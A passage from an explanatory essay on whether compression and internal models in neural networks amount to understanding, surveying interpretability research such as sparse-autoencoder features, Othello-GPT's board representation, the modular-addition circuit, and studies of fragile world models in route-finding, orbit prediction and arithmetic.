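and "A if and only if B" needs twelve letters instead of two. One could add the usual connectives back as abbreviations, but then the vocabulary would be as large as before. The reply works for everyday reasoning. For someone who studies logic itself, the discovery that one connective is enough is a real advance, so whether a compression improves understanding depends partly on what one is trying to understand.

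Tacit expertise raises the opposite worry, that there can be understanding without compression. People who sort day-old chicks by sex often can't explain how they do it, and Aristotle thought that practical wisdom couldn't be reduced to rules. Queloz and Beckmann answer that an internal model doesn't have to be in words. A wise judge has learned which features of a case matter and what is likely to follow from a decision, without storing every detail of every past case. They take the judge's success with new cases as evidence of compression. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the length of the judge's model. If success in new cases is the only evidence of compression, then compression can't also independently explain that success.

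### When conditions change

Compressing past data well doesn't guarantee success after a distribution shift. Grünwald claims good predictions only for future data from the same source, and Zhang and Liu also assume that new data come from the same distribution. Suppose the machine that printed alternating letters begins to print them in pairs, AABBAABB. The alternating rule is now right only half the time. If someone still gives its predictions a probability of 96%, each correct one costs 0.06 bits and each wrong one 4.64. The next 100 letters cost

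50 × 0.06 + 50 × 4.64 = 235 bits

which is more than twice what they would cost someone with no expectations at all.

Delétang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They trained three small networks on Wikipedia and used them to compress more Wikipedia text, as well as photographs and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the size of the model.

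| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, on excerpts of the same length | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| Network with 200,000 weights | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 |
| Network with 800,000 weights | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 |
| Network with 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

All three small networks beat gzip on Wikipedia but made the photographs and speech larger. The largest network was the best of the three on Wikipedia and the worst on the other two. Chinchilla did well on all three, although its training data were mainly text. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to pick up the patterns in an excerpt as it processes it. So a shift in the data that makes one system fail may not have that effect on a system with broader training. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites a finding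 by Huang and colleagues that language models' scores on tests of ability rise almost linearly with how well they compress. This supports a general link between compression and competence, but it doesn't show how well a particular model will perform after a particular change.

Fitting the training data more closely can even make a model worse at new cases. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that a model generalizes less well if training pushes its average surprisal below the entropy of the training data, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues found that presenting the same data in a different order could make a model fit them less well but do better on unfamiliar tasks. They propose measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random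 to it. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), models trained on data with more of this structure did better on later tasks. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value on this measure doesn't guarantee success on a new task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it.

Even a model that captures real dependences can be inaccurate in some conditions. Mercury's orbit departed slightly from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, suggested that another unseen planet was responsible. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Newton's theory is slightly inaccurate where gravity is as strong as it is near the Sun, and the orbits of the outer planets had not revealed this.

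Two models can also describe the past equally well and differ only when something changes. The weather observer might expect six hours of rain either whenever a cold front arrives or whenever a neighbour who follows the forecast leaves home with an umbrella. If the forecast is always right, both rules shorten the record by the same amount. After the neighbour moves away, only the cold-front rule still works. The observer could have found the difference earlier by asking the neighbour to carry the umbrella on a dry day.

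## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers can test a neural network much as the weather observer could test the umbrella rule. They can record every number it computes, change some of those numbers while it runs, and see whether its output changes as they predicted. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute, and it relies partly on tests like these.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such research to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear, such as a bridge's name in several languages and a photograph of it. State-of-the-world understanding connects things as they are connected in the world, and updates when those connections change. Principled understanding connects many separate facts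 through a rule that produces them all. The best-known evidence for each kind is a few years old, and much of it comes from small networks trained on a single task, but researchers have since checked and extended it.

### Concepts

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is something in the input that the network represents, and many researchers think that networks represent features as directions. To find how far a list of activations points in a certain direction, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only two numbers and the direction for "bridge" was (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) would score

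0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

while activations of (4, −3) would score 0. Neither number stands for bridges on its own.

A network layer seems to represent many more features than it has numbers, because the features' directions can overlap slightly. This makes the raw activations hard to read. To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations into a much larger set of units and is trained to rebuild the original activations from those units. A penalty for using many units at once keeps all but a few inactive for any given input. Often, each of the active units responds to something a person can name.

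Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main language models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

A unit that responds to the bridge might really be tracking bridges in general, or famous landmarks. Beckmann and Queloz discuss three tests that a feature should pass before anyone says that it represents the bridge:

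- Sensitivity: it responds when the bridge comes up, however the input describes it.
- Specificity: it responds strongly only when the bridge comes up.
- Causal use: the network uses it to produce its output, and this helps explain why the output is right.

The evidence for sensitivity is suggestive. This feature was, on average, more active than any other on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that sensitivity is hard to measure properly, because an unbiased sample of texts about a concept is hard to generate.

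To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages that activated the feature. The passages that activated it strongly were all clearly about the bridge, while those that activated it weakly included some about other San Francisco landmarks. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that by the same ratings, text at the median activation level is "irrelevant" to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. So the name fits the feature when it is strongly active, but it is less clear what the feature represents when it is less active.

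The third test requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model would normally have said it had no physical form, but when a user asked about this, it now replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Anthropic let the public use the altered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross.

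This shows that the feature can control what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, when its activation is never close to ten times its maximum. A more informative feature in the same model responds to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same typo in English directions. It also responds to code that divides by zero. When the researchers raised the feature's activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they lowered it on the code with the typo, the model gave the result that the program would have produced without the mistake. The rest of the computation still worked sensibly with this one piece of information changed, which suggests that the model normally uses the feature to predict what faulty code will do.

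Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from networks with random weights. Finding an interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that the network learned it, which is another reason to use the causal test.

### States of the world

A model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge may still place it in the wrong city. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a network can store the bridge's location in weights that turn activity in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction into activity in the "San Francisco" direction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes more systematic knowledge found by Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the activations of the language model Llama-2.

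Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, wanted to know whether a network could keep track of something that, unlike the location of a city, changes at every step. They chose the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of who played where doesn't directly give the current position.

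Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. Nothing in the data stated the rules, or even that C5 is next to D5. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

The model might have memorized common sequences of moves. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the error rate on the missing games was only 0.02%. Some of the same positions can arise from other openings, so the test doesn't show that every position was new. But the copy couldn't have memorized these sequences, because none of them were in its training data.

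Li and colleagues then looked for the board using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Each probe classified one square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra, non-linear layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but were still wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network.

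This left a doubt, because the moves determine the board, and a powerful enough probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. This raised accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

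A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let s be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". A disc is black exactly when

s × t = 1

and no weighted sum of s and t can separate the black discs from the white ones. If the network represents s, a linear probe for "black" will therefore find very little. Representing s also makes sense for this task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once the discs are "mine" and "yours".

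Even 99.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe could do with cruder information. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates this by giving a linear probe only a record of who placed a disc where, ignoring all later changes of colour. That is enough for about 80% accuracy on "mine" and "yours". The same study's probe on the network's activations reached 98.6%, so it recovered

(0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.93

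or 93% of what was left to explain. For "black" and "white", the linear probe did slightly worse on the activations than on the crude record.

Probes show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore took 1,000 positions and altered the activations until the probe indicated a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the network averaged 0.06 errors per position.

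These impossible boards are the study's most relevant result for robust competence. The training data could not have contained them, so the network must have been applying something close to the general rule for legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

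Later studies have mostly strengthened the result:

- *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes work with the new labels, even on a version of the network with a single layer.
- Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game. With all 20 million games, each chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, and their internal representations of the board were very similar. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between about 3% and 6%.
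- *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions that the probes had found and trained new probes on what remained. Their accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing, so the network doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board.
- Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can also tell legal moves from illegal ones, and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. The total probability that the network gives to illegal moves grows during a game, reaching 7.1% near the end.

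Othello-GPT is also useful for testing sparse autoencoders, because researchers know which features to expect. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board. A language model may therefore contain features that a sparse autoencoder fails to find.

### The jet-stream objection

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model that calculates only the temperature, pressure and wind at each point on a grid. Jet streams will form in the simulation, and a classifier with the right background knowledge could find them, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Perhaps the Othello board is in the network only in the way that jet streams are in the climate model.

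Their first reply is that a linear probe does so little computation that the network must already have put the information into a simple form. This is a good answer to the worry that a powerful classifier has found a board that the network doesn't represent, but it doesn't show that the network uses the board.

The second reply, the argument from isomorphism, is that the network's representation has the same structure as the board. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, and the rows and columns formed a recognizable grid. An ordinary program could store the squares at arbitrary memory addresses, with no such pattern. However, Li and colleagues had found a jumbled grid even in an untrained network, so some of the pattern may come from the method.

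In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) split the board representation into a code for each square and a code for its contents. The codes for the squares again reflected the rows and columns. When they used these codes to change several squares at once, the network's predicted moves were almost always right for the new board. This shows that the network uses the information about what is on each square. It is less clear whether the network also uses the similarity between the codes for neighbouring squares.

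The third reply is that editing the network's internal board changes its moves. A sceptic could answer that the climate model behaves the same way, since altering the winds to shift a jet stream north would shift the storms too. But no step of the climate model takes the jet stream as an input. In Othello-GPT, researchers can change a single disc by adding a single direction to the activations, and the later layers respond as the rules require. The linear and causal results are much more convincing together than either is alone, because they show that the network has something like an adjustable variable for each square and that later steps depend on it.

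This is strong evidence of an internal model, though of a very small world. Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information. Even here, late in a game, the network often computes the legal moves before its representation of the board is complete.

### Principles

A network that tracks a board represents the board's current state. Beckmann and Queloz look for principled understanding in circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a reusable procedure. A simple example is the induction head, which helps language models continue a repeated sequence. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" comes up again later, one component has already marked "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael", and another finds this mark and makes "Jordan" a more likely next token. The procedure works equally well for random tokens that the model has never seen together. Beckmann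 and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it copies a pattern without connecting any facts.

Their main example is a network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained a small network on 30% of them. The network received the numbers only as labels, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55.

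The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those questions rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues then worked out what the trained network was doing.

It places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. If the whole circle stands for 113, then 55 corresponds to an angle of 175.2° and 71 to an angle of 226.2°. Turning through one and then the other gives

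175.2° + 226.2° = 401.4°

which is a full turn of 360° plus 41.4°. And 41.4° is the angle for 13. The network needs no separate step for subtracting 113, because a full turn ends where it started.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and it combines two angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then has to choose among 113 possible answers. For each answer c, it in effect turns back by the angle for c and measures how close this comes to the starting point:

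score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The correct answer always scores 1 because the rotation ends exactly at the starting point.

A single frequency doesn't clearly separate the correct answer from all the wrong ones. At frequency 1, the wrong answer 14 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. At frequency 50, the same small difference in the answer becomes nearly half a turn, so 14 scores only about −0.94, but another wrong answer, 65, scores about 0.998. The network avoids both problems by adding up the scores from several frequencies. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores of five answers to 55 + 71, with these frequencies weighted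 equally (the network's real weights differ somewhat).

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 50 | The network's five frequencies added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.935 | −1.97 |
| 22 | 0.877 | 0.994 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.630 | 0.877 | 2.59 |
| 65 | −0.969 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

With these weights, none of the 112 wrong answers outscores 29, so the correct answer's score is easily the highest. With only frequencies 1 and 50, the wrong answer 22 would have scored 1.87, close to the correct answer's 2.

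Nanda, Chan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else cut the average error measure by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 internal units with simple formulas of sines and cosines without changing its accuracy.

### What happened during training

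The same technique revealed how the network had changed from memorizing to calculating. At many points in training, Nanda, Chan and colleagues measured how well it did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

- Memorization, up to about pass 1,400. The network learned the training questions without using the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation, up to about pass 9,400. It relied more and more on rotation for the training questions, but its performance on the other questions hardly improved.
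- Cleanup, up to about pass 14,000. The memorized answers faded, and accuracy on the other questions shot up.

Weight decay, a training setting that constantly pushes the weights towards zero, seems to have driven the change. The rotation circuit can answer every question with smaller weights than the memorized answers need, so weight decay favours it, rather as the penalty λ favours simpler models. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the change never happened. With enough training data, the networks improved on familiar and unfamiliar questions at the same time.

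During circuit formation, the network's scores on both sets of questions stayed almost flat while its method changed. Measurements of the network's internals revealed a coming improvement that the scores didn't show. But these measurements depended on the five frequencies, which the researchers had found by studying the finished network. The researchers still had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

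Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit satisfies the main conditions in philosophers' accounts of explanatory understanding. It replaces thousands of separate facts with one procedure that also correctly answers questions that weren't in the training data. They call this understanding crystallized, because the circuit can't change after training. The circuit is robust throughout its narrow subject, but the old circles would no longer fit if the modulus changed from 113 to 112.

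Other networks solve the same problem somewhat differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which the number of frequencies, and sometimes the circuit itself, depended on the network's design and training settings. So we can't tell which circuit a network uses just from knowing that it has mastered modular addition.

Modular multiplication seemed to need a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looked messy largely because researchers had analysed it with the mathematics of addition. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, it became simpler when described in the right terms. The network uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 numbers, for instance, 3² gives 2 and 3³ gives 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which gives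 5.

### Circuits in larger models

Researchers have since found circuits in full-size language models. Beckmann and Queloz describe 2025 work at Anthropic that traced how Claude models produced particular outputs, including medical diagnoses and lines of poetry. When one of these models added 36 and 59, some components estimated the sum at around 92, while others computed its last digit, 5. Combining these results gave 95. Another circuit, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, helps determine when the model starts a new line of text. It compares the number of characters so far in the line with the usual line length by rotating one representation relative to the other, much as the small network did with numbers.

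These findings make it hard to argue that large models only match superficial patterns. But they are less complete than the explanation of modular addition, which covers every question the network can receive. A circuit traced for one diagnosis shows how the model reached that diagnosis, but the model may reach the next one differently.

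## Does having an internal model guarantee robust competence?

A network can represent part of its subject correctly and still fail in cases that seem to require only that part. An internal model supports robust competence only if it is accurate, covers the cases that matter, and is what the network uses to produce its answers. Othello-GPT's board representation and the modular addition circuit come close to meeting these conditions within their narrow domains. Researchers have also studied networks that don't meet them, despite scoring almost perfectly on ordinary tests.

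### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. Using the start and end points of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, they generated a route for each ride and wrote it as a list containing the start, the destination and compass directions. They trained the networks only on these lists, to predict the next item. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

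The networks gave drivable routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of start and destination they hadn't seen. The network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Probes could also read the current intersection from the networks' activations in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting a legal next step can be too easy a test. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

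So they tested longer continuations. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination are in the same situation, so the same further directions should be possible for both. If the intersection or destination differs, some series of directions will be possible for only one of the routes. The fourth column of the table shows how often the network treated two routes in the same situation alike. For routes in different situations, the last column shows how many of the distinguishing continuations the network got right.

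| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by probe | Same situation treated alike | Different situations separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the intersections in their real places and added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the network trained on random walks had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a check, they drew another map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

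They then added detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's chosen direction with another legal one picked at random, always making sure the destination could still be reached. The table shows how many routes could still be driven.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
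| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Even the fall to 69% is worse than it looks. The lists of shortest routes average about 40 items. If the test routes were similar, the share with no detour at all would be

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about two-thirds. So the network seems to have coped with very few of the detours it met.

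The network trained on random walks also had an impossible map, and it treated routes in the same situation alike only half the time, yet it handled frequent detours almost perfectly. Random walks pass through places that no sensible driver would visit on the way to a destination, so detours were not very different from its training data. The errors in its map began to affect its performance under the most frequent detours, when three in four directions were not the network's own. An inaccurate internal model can therefore support competence over a wide range of situations, provided that its errors lie mostly outside that range.

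Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in Othello when they compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on random legal moves. Both did well on the usual tests, but after detours the network trained on random moves still played near-perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

An internal model can also be accurate for one kind of question and useless for another. Kepler could predict where a planet would be but could not calculate the force on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's laws.

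They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a small set of new examples. This time it had to predict the force between a planet and its star. According to Newton, this is

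F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter.

The network's predictions were poor. To see what law they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

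F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

and three of the five left out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the mass from the positions, which might make the task unfair. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions still did not follow Newton's law.

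Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules rather than one compact model. The evidence better supports the claim that it hadn't learned Newton's law. If predictions fit no simple formula, a search for one may return a different bad fit for each sample, so the five formulas don't necessarily correspond to five rules inside the network. The simulated planets also didn't pull on one another, so Kepler's laws were enough to predict all their positions, and the original training didn't require the network to represent forces.

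The same study tested networks trained on Othello with a more general method. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. A network that based its learning on the board should give the same label to any two sequences that lead to the same board. On this measure, a network like Othello-GPT scored 0.70 out of 1, and an untrained network scored 0.71.

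The networks seemed to sort boards by their legal moves instead. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and telling them apart does little to help a network that only has to predict legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the networks often made errors that didn't change which moves were legal. Still, what the networks had learned helped with some new tasks. After fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs, the network trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

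A system can have the right principle available and still not apply it. In a small experiment, researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading language models of early 2025, a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had been trained on plenty of physics, but the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so they had to infer that Newton's law was relevant.

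### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models often do simple arithmetic well, and they could do it with a general procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights. They chose short problems, such as 226 − 68, whose answers were single tokens. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

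To find the components that mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the components they found accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, accounted for most of those layers' effect on the answer.

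Most of these units followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made those answers more likely. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to a rule of this kind.

Several weak rules together can pick out one answer. Suppose that four rules apply to 226 − 68:

- The answer is between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 possibilities.
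- It is even, which leaves 16.
- It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, which leaves 158, 168 and 178.
- It is between 140 and 160, which leaves only 158.

The real rules add support to answers rather than ruling them out, but they combine in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues checked this by switching off all the units for one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could often do without one rule because others still supported the right answer.

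They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorization and a general algorithm. The rules capture real regularities, such as the fact that an even number minus an even number is always even, and they work for problems the model has never seen. But a rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a seven-digit number, whereas someone who can carry digits can add numbers of any length.

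Users would also find the errors hard to anticipate, because nothing obvious about a problem shows that the model will get it wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems to which few units were relevant, but more units were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

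The researchers tracked the rules through training in one of the older models. The rules appeared early and gradually approached their final form, with no sign of a late change to a general method like the one in the modular addition network. The results might differ for models that read numbers one digit at a time. They also cover only immediate answers, and models that write out their working or run a calculator program can solve the same problem in another way.

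### Rules and shortcuts in the same network

A language model can have both heuristics and more general mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz therefore suggest asking which mechanisms carry out a given task, rather than how sophisticated language models are as a class. They add that this mixture affects how far people should trust a model.

Othello-GPT uses its internal model of the board, but late in a game it often works out the legal moves before it has worked out the complete board, so it can't be relying on the complete board in those cases. Nikankin and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that the network predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics. Some would be easy to learn. Near the end of a game, for example, few squares are empty, and the list of moves shows directly which ones they are. Relying on such heuristics may help explain why the network gives more probability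 to illegal moves as the game goes on.

Finding a good mechanism in a network therefore doesn't show how often the network depends on it. Suppose that a general mechanism handles 80% of the cases on a test and gets 99% of them right, while a shortcut handles the rest and gets 95% right. The score is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.982

Now suppose that conditions change, so that the shortcut takes over 60% of the cases and gets only 30% of them right. The score becomes

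0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.576

although the general mechanism is as accurate as ever. Someone who had examined only that mechanism would have expected the system to cope.

### The same picture from two networks

Networks with the same behaviour can also be organized very differently internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network receives the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can display the activity of each internal unit as a picture too.

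The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of random variations. The researchers then took a second network with the same layout but random starting weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the first network's picture of a skull, and the two pictures look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and the same units shape both sides of the skull. The trained network's patterns are a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied a single weight in the Picbreeder network, the skull sometimes opened its mouth wider or winked. In the trained network, every change distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

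They call the trained network's organization "fractured" because it splits what could be one piece of information into several, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem. As a hint of this, they report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but gave 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, although the kind of object should not affect the total.

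The skulls don't show that fractured networks are brittle. Both networks draw the skull equally well, giving the right colour for every point, and users don't normally change a system's weights. Picbreeder's users may also have favoured networks that change in orderly ways, since those would produce more appealing variations. Kumar and colleagues' argument concerns further training and subjects that, unlike the skull, the training data can't fully cover. Further training does change the weights, and turning one face into another should be easier if a single change affects both sides. Most subjects are too large for the data to cover, and where examples are scarce, a network that represents a principle only in scattered pieces may fail to apply it.

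### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn concludes from cases like these that neural networks often capture real regularities, but usually in variables that don't suit the subject and in pieces that are reliable only locally. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

In one example, Freeborn trained two systems on a small set of observations of Mars by Tycho Brahe, whose records Kepler used. The set included 12 observations from dates when Mars was opposite the Sun in the sky. Both systems predict where Mars will appear on a given date.

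The baseline system fits one curve to Mars's longitude in the sky and another to its latitude. Each curve consists of straight pieces joined end to end. The system reproduces the observed positions, and Freeborn credits it with picking up some real regularities, such as the way Mars periodically seems to reverse direction. But these angles are awkward variables because they mix the motions of Mars and the Earth. Nothing in the curves corresponds to the shape of either orbit. The curves also give no reason to expect another reversal after the last observation, since each one eventually continues in a straight line.

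The other system first works out where Mars and the Earth are in their orbits around the Sun, and then calculates the direction from one to the other. It has only a few numbers to learn, including the time Mars takes to go round the Sun and the eccentricity of its orbit, which measures how far the orbit is from a circle. It arrived at 687.05 days and 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 days and 0.093. An eccentricity of 0.096 means that

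(1 + 0.096) / (1 − 0.096) ≈ 1.21

so Mars is about 21% further from the Sun at its most distant point than at its nearest. The baseline system cannot answer a question about this at all. Freeborn acknowledges that the second system did not discover the ellipse, because he had built Kepler's assumptions into it. The comparison shows how much depends on the variables in which a system learns.

According to Freeborn, understanding can be fractured in several ways:

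- The network may compute in unsuitable variables, like the baseline system for Mars.
- It may use many local rules in place of a few general principles, as the language models did for arithmetic.
- A small change to the input may move it from one piece to another, and so change the answer for no good reason.
- It may rely on something that goes with the right answer only in the training data, as BERT relied on the word "not".
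- It may mix together factors that ought to be separate, such as how many things there are and what they are.

He gives three reasons why this is common. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, most of which are patchworks. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to reach a patchwork before it reaches a general solution. And once the patchwork gives good enough answers, the usual training objective provides little pressure to replace it.

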